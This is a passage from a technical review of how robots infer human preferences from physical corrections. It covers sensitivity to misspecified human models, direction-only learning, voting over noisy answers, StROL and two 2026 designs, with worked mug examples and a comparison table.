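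The results held up fairly well for new people. On participants who hadn't contributed any training data, five of the six models inferred goals about as well as before, and the adapted version of MILE did significantly worse. Only the model trained on 30 points of the corrected motion became significantly worse at predicting the time of an intervention. The test shows that people's habits of intervening were similar enough for the models to transfer, but everyone in the study did the same task with the same correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the models could handle people who want different things.

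Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to change the robot's behaviour, leaving that to future work. Doing so would be a harder test, because people would step in at different times as the robot improved. In the 2025 study, the average time of intervention differed by about a second between the competent and incompetent robots when the robots' movements were direct or easy to read. Values learned from the timing of corrections to an incompetent robot might therefore mislead the same robot once it became competent.

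## How much does an error in the model of the person matter?

Every method so far relies on some model of how people behave, and no such model is exactly right. If small errors in the model caused only small errors in the learned preferences, a rough model would be good enough, and improving it would steadily improve the robot. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that small errors in the model can cause large errors in the learned preferences in the worst case, but cause only small ones under conditions that seem fairly natural.

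### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues consider a robot that picks whichever reward weights make the person's actions most probable under its model of the person. They measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its probability in the model, averaged over the person's real behaviour, and it is zero for a perfect model.

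For any set of observed actions, and any divergence above zero between the person and the robot's model of them, there could be a person whose true weights differ from the robot's estimate by at least half the greatest possible distance between two sets of weights. This result applies when actions vary continuously, as the force of a push does.

Suppose the robot's model gives a downward push of 3.217 newtons a probability density of 0.2 per newton if the person wants the mug low and 0.1 if they don't care. The robot treats this push as two-to-one evidence for "low". But the model omits a spike in how people who don't care push. In a band one millionth of a newton wide around 3.217 newtons, the true density of their pushes is 100 per newton, and everywhere else it is very slightly lower than the model predicts.

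Only one in 10,000 of their pushes falls within this band, so the divergence is 0.0006. Yet a push that falls there is 500 times as probable from someone who doesn't care as from someone who wants the mug low. Narrowing the band brings the divergence closer to zero without changing that ratio. The proof places a band like this around every action the robot observed and sets the person's true weights far from the robot's estimate. The estimate doesn't change, because the robot's model doesn't include the bands.

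People are very unlikely to behave like this, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the bands have to match the observed actions exactly. In the mug example, coarser measurement also removes most of the problem. If the robot's sensor rounds forces to the nearest hundredth of a newton, the correct odds are about 1.8 to one in favour of "low", close to the robot's estimate of two to one.

### When the error stays small

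The reassuring result requires the model to be strongly log-concave in the weights. This means that if the observed action is fixed and the weights vary, the logarithm of the action's probability forms a single peak whose curvature is at least some positive number c everywhere. Hong and colleagues assume this for both the model and the real person, and prove that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

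The divergence is now an average over the situations the person encounters, for their true weights.

With plenty of data, the true weights fit the data worse than the robot's estimate does, but on average by no more than the divergence. If the curvature is at least c, weights at a distance d from the estimate fit worse by at least cd²/2. The estimate therefore can't be far from the true weights unless the divergence is large.

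In the mug example with the exact normaliser, where the effort penalty is a quarter of the squared change in the height count, c is 2. Suppose someone with a weight of −1 lowers the mug by three units on average, while the model predicts two. The robot then settles on a weight of −1.5. The squared error and the divergence are both 0.25, so the error is exactly at the limit. The approximated normaliser behind the one-line rule makes the logarithm linear in the weights, so c is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

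Some sensible behaviour also violates the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which moving up is the best choice if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not between them. Observing that move supports two separate ranges of rewards, so there is no single peak.

The theorem also assumes that, in a given situation, the person's choice of action doesn't depend on their earlier actions. In the earlier example of a person who always pulls the mug towards themselves, the robot's model was exactly right about any single push by a randomly chosen person, but many pushes by the same person still made the robot confident of the wrong weight.

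### Do better models give better rewards?

Hong and colleagues derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, but these can be very loose. A short-sighted person might value a reward one step away at 90 per cent of an immediate one, while the model assumes 98 per cent. With five possible actions and rewards of up to 3, the limit on the divergence is 1,200, which is too high to be useful, and the experiments are more informative.

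In three grid worlds, simulated people were either short-sighted or too confident that their moves would succeed. In a computer game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward grew as the model diverged from the person's behavior, usually less than proportionally, and small divergences did not produce large errors.

The researchers then trained a network to imitate the pooled play of ten real people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. This network stood in for the person, and the researchers gave the robot a series of models of that person, ranging from near-perfect play to the network itself. The closer the model was to the network, the more accurately the robot inferred the reward.

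This is good evidence that better models help, but each step in the series moved directly towards the correct model. A researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another might not see the same steady improvement. None of these experiments involved physical pushes.

### Using only the direction of a push

Another response is to assume less about people. In *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022) ignore how hard someone pushes. They assume only that the push starts to improve the motion, meaning its direction is within 90 degrees of the direction of fastest improvement. This is easier to satisfy than assuming that the corrected motion is better, because someone can push in the right direction but go too far.

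Each push then gives an inequality:

θ · h + b > 0

Here h is the rate at which the push starts to change the feature counts, and b is the rate at which it changes the parts of the reward that the robot already knows, such as reaching the goal. The robot discards all weights that break the inequality. Its plan was the best one for its current estimate, so no small push can improve the plan under that estimate. The sum is therefore zero there, and the boundary of the cut passes through the current estimate. By keeping its estimate near the middle of the remaining weights, the robot can discard roughly half of them with each push. Jin and colleagues give a guaranteed minimum, which for four weights is a quarter of the remaining volume.

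Suppose the weight on height lies between −4 and 4 and its true value is −1.2. The robot starts at 0. A push down rules out everything above 0, and the robot moves to −2, the middle of what remains. The mug is now too low, so the person should push up, but their hand slips and they push down. The robot discards everything above −2, including the true weight. Later pushes can only bring the estimate back towards −2. After ten more pushes, all correct, the remaining range is 0.002 wide, so the robot appears to have found the weight precisely.

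To allow for noise, Jin and colleagues let the robot average several pushes on the same plan before it narrows the range of possible weights. This helps if the errors cancel, but one hard slip can outweigh two gentle pushes in the right direction. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a related method that can detect a different failure, in which the robot's starting range does not contain suitable weights.

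Seventeen people tested a method that used only the direction of their corrections in two computer games, guiding a robot arm past an obstacle and a drone through a gate. They succeeded more often, and with fewer corrections, than when they used a method that also took account of each correction's size. However, they gave corrections on a keyboard, and the second method inferred size from how long they held a key, which is probably a poorer signal than the force of a real push.

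### Allowing for wrong answers

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single cut with a vote. The robot learns from batches of people's choices between two motions. Each candidate reward gets one vote for every choice it agrees with. If designers allow for a share γ of wrong choices in a batch of N, the robot keeps all candidates with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down.

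In a batch of three with one wrong answer, setting γ to one third means that two votes are enough to keep the true reward. The same idea would work for pushes. If two gentle pushes go up and one hard slip goes down, the vote still favours up, because each push counts once regardless of force.

Xie and colleagues tested this in simulation by reversing some of the answers. In a task where a simulated figure learned to walk, the voting method's score fell from 459 with no wrong answers to 417 with 30 per cent wrong, while a standard method's score fell from 444 to 277. The voting method had an advantage because γ matched the true error rate. In a separate test with 20 per cent wrong answers, setting γ to 30 per cent did little harm, but setting it to zero made performance much worse.

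The guarantee holds only if no batch contains more errors than the designers allowed for. A single batch over that limit can permanently remove the true reward. If each answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two errors. The number of errors would vary even more between batches if people repeated their mistakes.

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) presents a softer version. Its method, CLIC, treats a correction as evidence for a set of acceptable actions. For a directional correction, the set is a cone, which designers can widen if people's aim is poor. The cone's edges are gradual, so an action just outside it becomes less probable instead of impossible. The robot combines many such sets to learn how to act, without learning reward weights. The proof that it eventually finds the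 right action still requires every set to contain at least one good action.

### Comparing a correction with its neighbours

Mehta and Losey's robot needs no list of features and learns to rank each correction above slightly altered copies of it. The method therefore relies on people's corrections being better than those copies, which can be harder to achieve than improving on the robot's plan.

Suppose someone wants a height count of 3 and lowers the mug from 8 to 6, intending to continue later. A copy at 5.5 would suit them better, but the networks learn to rate 6 higher. The robot may then aim for 6 until the person corrects it again. Wang and Fitzgerald avoid this error by comparing the correction only with the motion it replaced.

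### Changing the learning rule

Designers can also leave the person's pushes as they are and change how the robot responds to them. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, begin with the requirement that each update should bring the estimate closer to the true weights. If g is the update before multiplication by the step size α, and e is the true weights minus the estimate, this means

α‖g‖² < 2e · g

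With one weight, an update improves the estimate only if it goes in the right direction and covers less than twice the remaining distance. Suppose the true weight on height is −1, the estimate is −0.8 and α is 0.1. Under the one-line rule, a push that lowers the height count by two moves the estimate to −1. A push that lowers it by five moves the estimate to −1.3, which is further from the truth than before.

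StROL uses a neural network to add a correction to the original rule, and trains the network before the robot meets anyone. Designers provide a simulated person and a prior over likely preferences. The simulation repeatedly draws a preference, works out the ideal push for teaching it and adds random error to that push. Training then adjusts the network to maximize the average margin by which the updates satisfy the inequality. Some updates may still fail to satisfy it, even in simulation.

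In one example, people either want a cup kept away from a laptop or want it to go straight to its goal. After training, a wide range of pushes teaches the robot to avoid the laptop, and the opposite range teaches it to go straight. The robot treats a clumsy push as a sign of the nearest likely preference. This makes it harder to teach a preference that the designers considered unlikely, so StROL limits its adjustment to each update to the size of the original update.

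Mehta and colleagues simulated 100 people correcting a robot arm. StROL lost less reward than the one-line rule, the one-weight rule and a filter based on situational confidence, even when the people were noisier than those it had trained on. When its prior was wrong, it did no better than these methods.

Twelve people then pushed a real robot arm to teach it three ways of carrying a cup, one of which was absent from the prior. With StROL, the arm lost less reward and people spent less time correcting it than with the one-weight rule or the filter. Those comparisons average over the three tasks, so they don't show how much StROL helped with the task absent from the prior.

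### Two designs from October 2026

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that learns from a person's corrections without assuming that they are the right actions. The robot can already do most of a task but fails at the parts that need precision. A person adjusts its movements with a handheld controller in eight to ten attempts per task. The robot uses the moments just before each adjustment to learn when it is likely to need help, and the adjustments themselves to learn which combinations of joint movements are worth trying. Two or three combinations accounted for at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the adjustments to the arm's seven joints.

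The robot then experiments on its own within these limits, and a reward for completing the task determines what it does. It tries each combination in both directions, so even an adjustment in the wrong direction can show it where to search. Over 12 attempts at each of three tasks, the average success rate rose from 33.3 to 75.0 per cent. A robot that imitated the adjustments succeeded in 11 of its 36 attempts, or 31 per cent, but it also had to control all seven joints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

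The design works because the robot can check whether it has stacked a tray or inserted a pen. It cannot check how close a particular person wants a mug to their laptop, which is what the other methods try to learn. The design also depends on when people choose to intervene, which may differ between people.

The other design comes from Ngui and colleagues, whose robot learns from people moving objects instead of its arm. It needs an editable scene and descriptions of the objects, such as whether a cup is open. The training of its networks assumes that the problem shrinks steadily during an edit, which would fail if someone moved a laptop too far and then brought it back.

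These descriptions let the robot learn preferences that depend on what it is carrying. In one test, it had to avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. Models that received the cup's description learned to treat open and closed cups differently, while an earlier method without that information treated them alike. The researchers did not address how much a person cares about each learned feature, which they leave for future work.

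| Method | Assumption it drops | What it needs instead | Does it treat inputs separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | The size of a push is meaningful | Every push, or average of pushes, starts to improve the motion | Yes, though an exact repeat adds nothing |
| Xie and colleagues | Every answer is correct | A limit on wrong answers in each batch | Yes, one vote each |
| CLIC | A correction is exactly the right action | A set that contains a good action | Yes |
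| Mehta and Losey | The robot has a list of features | Corrections that are better than similar motions | Yes |
| StROL | People's pushes suit the original learning rule | A prior and a simulated person | Yes, one update at a time |
| Singh and colleagues | A correction is the right action | A reward for completing the task | It pools them to guide its search |
| Ngui and colleagues | Feedback has to move the robot | An editable scene and object descriptions | Yes, as separate examples |

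None of these methods links one push to the next as the sequence model does. In the grocery-bag example, the first push squeezes the bag and lowers the reward for person A, who dislikes distortion. A directional rule would therefore discard A's weights immediately, and the restoring push couldn't bring them back. Every squeezing push counts against A's weights, so voting would help only if designers allowed for half the pushes being wrong. The robot would then learn much more slowly from ordinary pushes. StROL might learn to interpret the squeeze correctly, but only if the simulated people it trained on also squeezed the bag before moving it.
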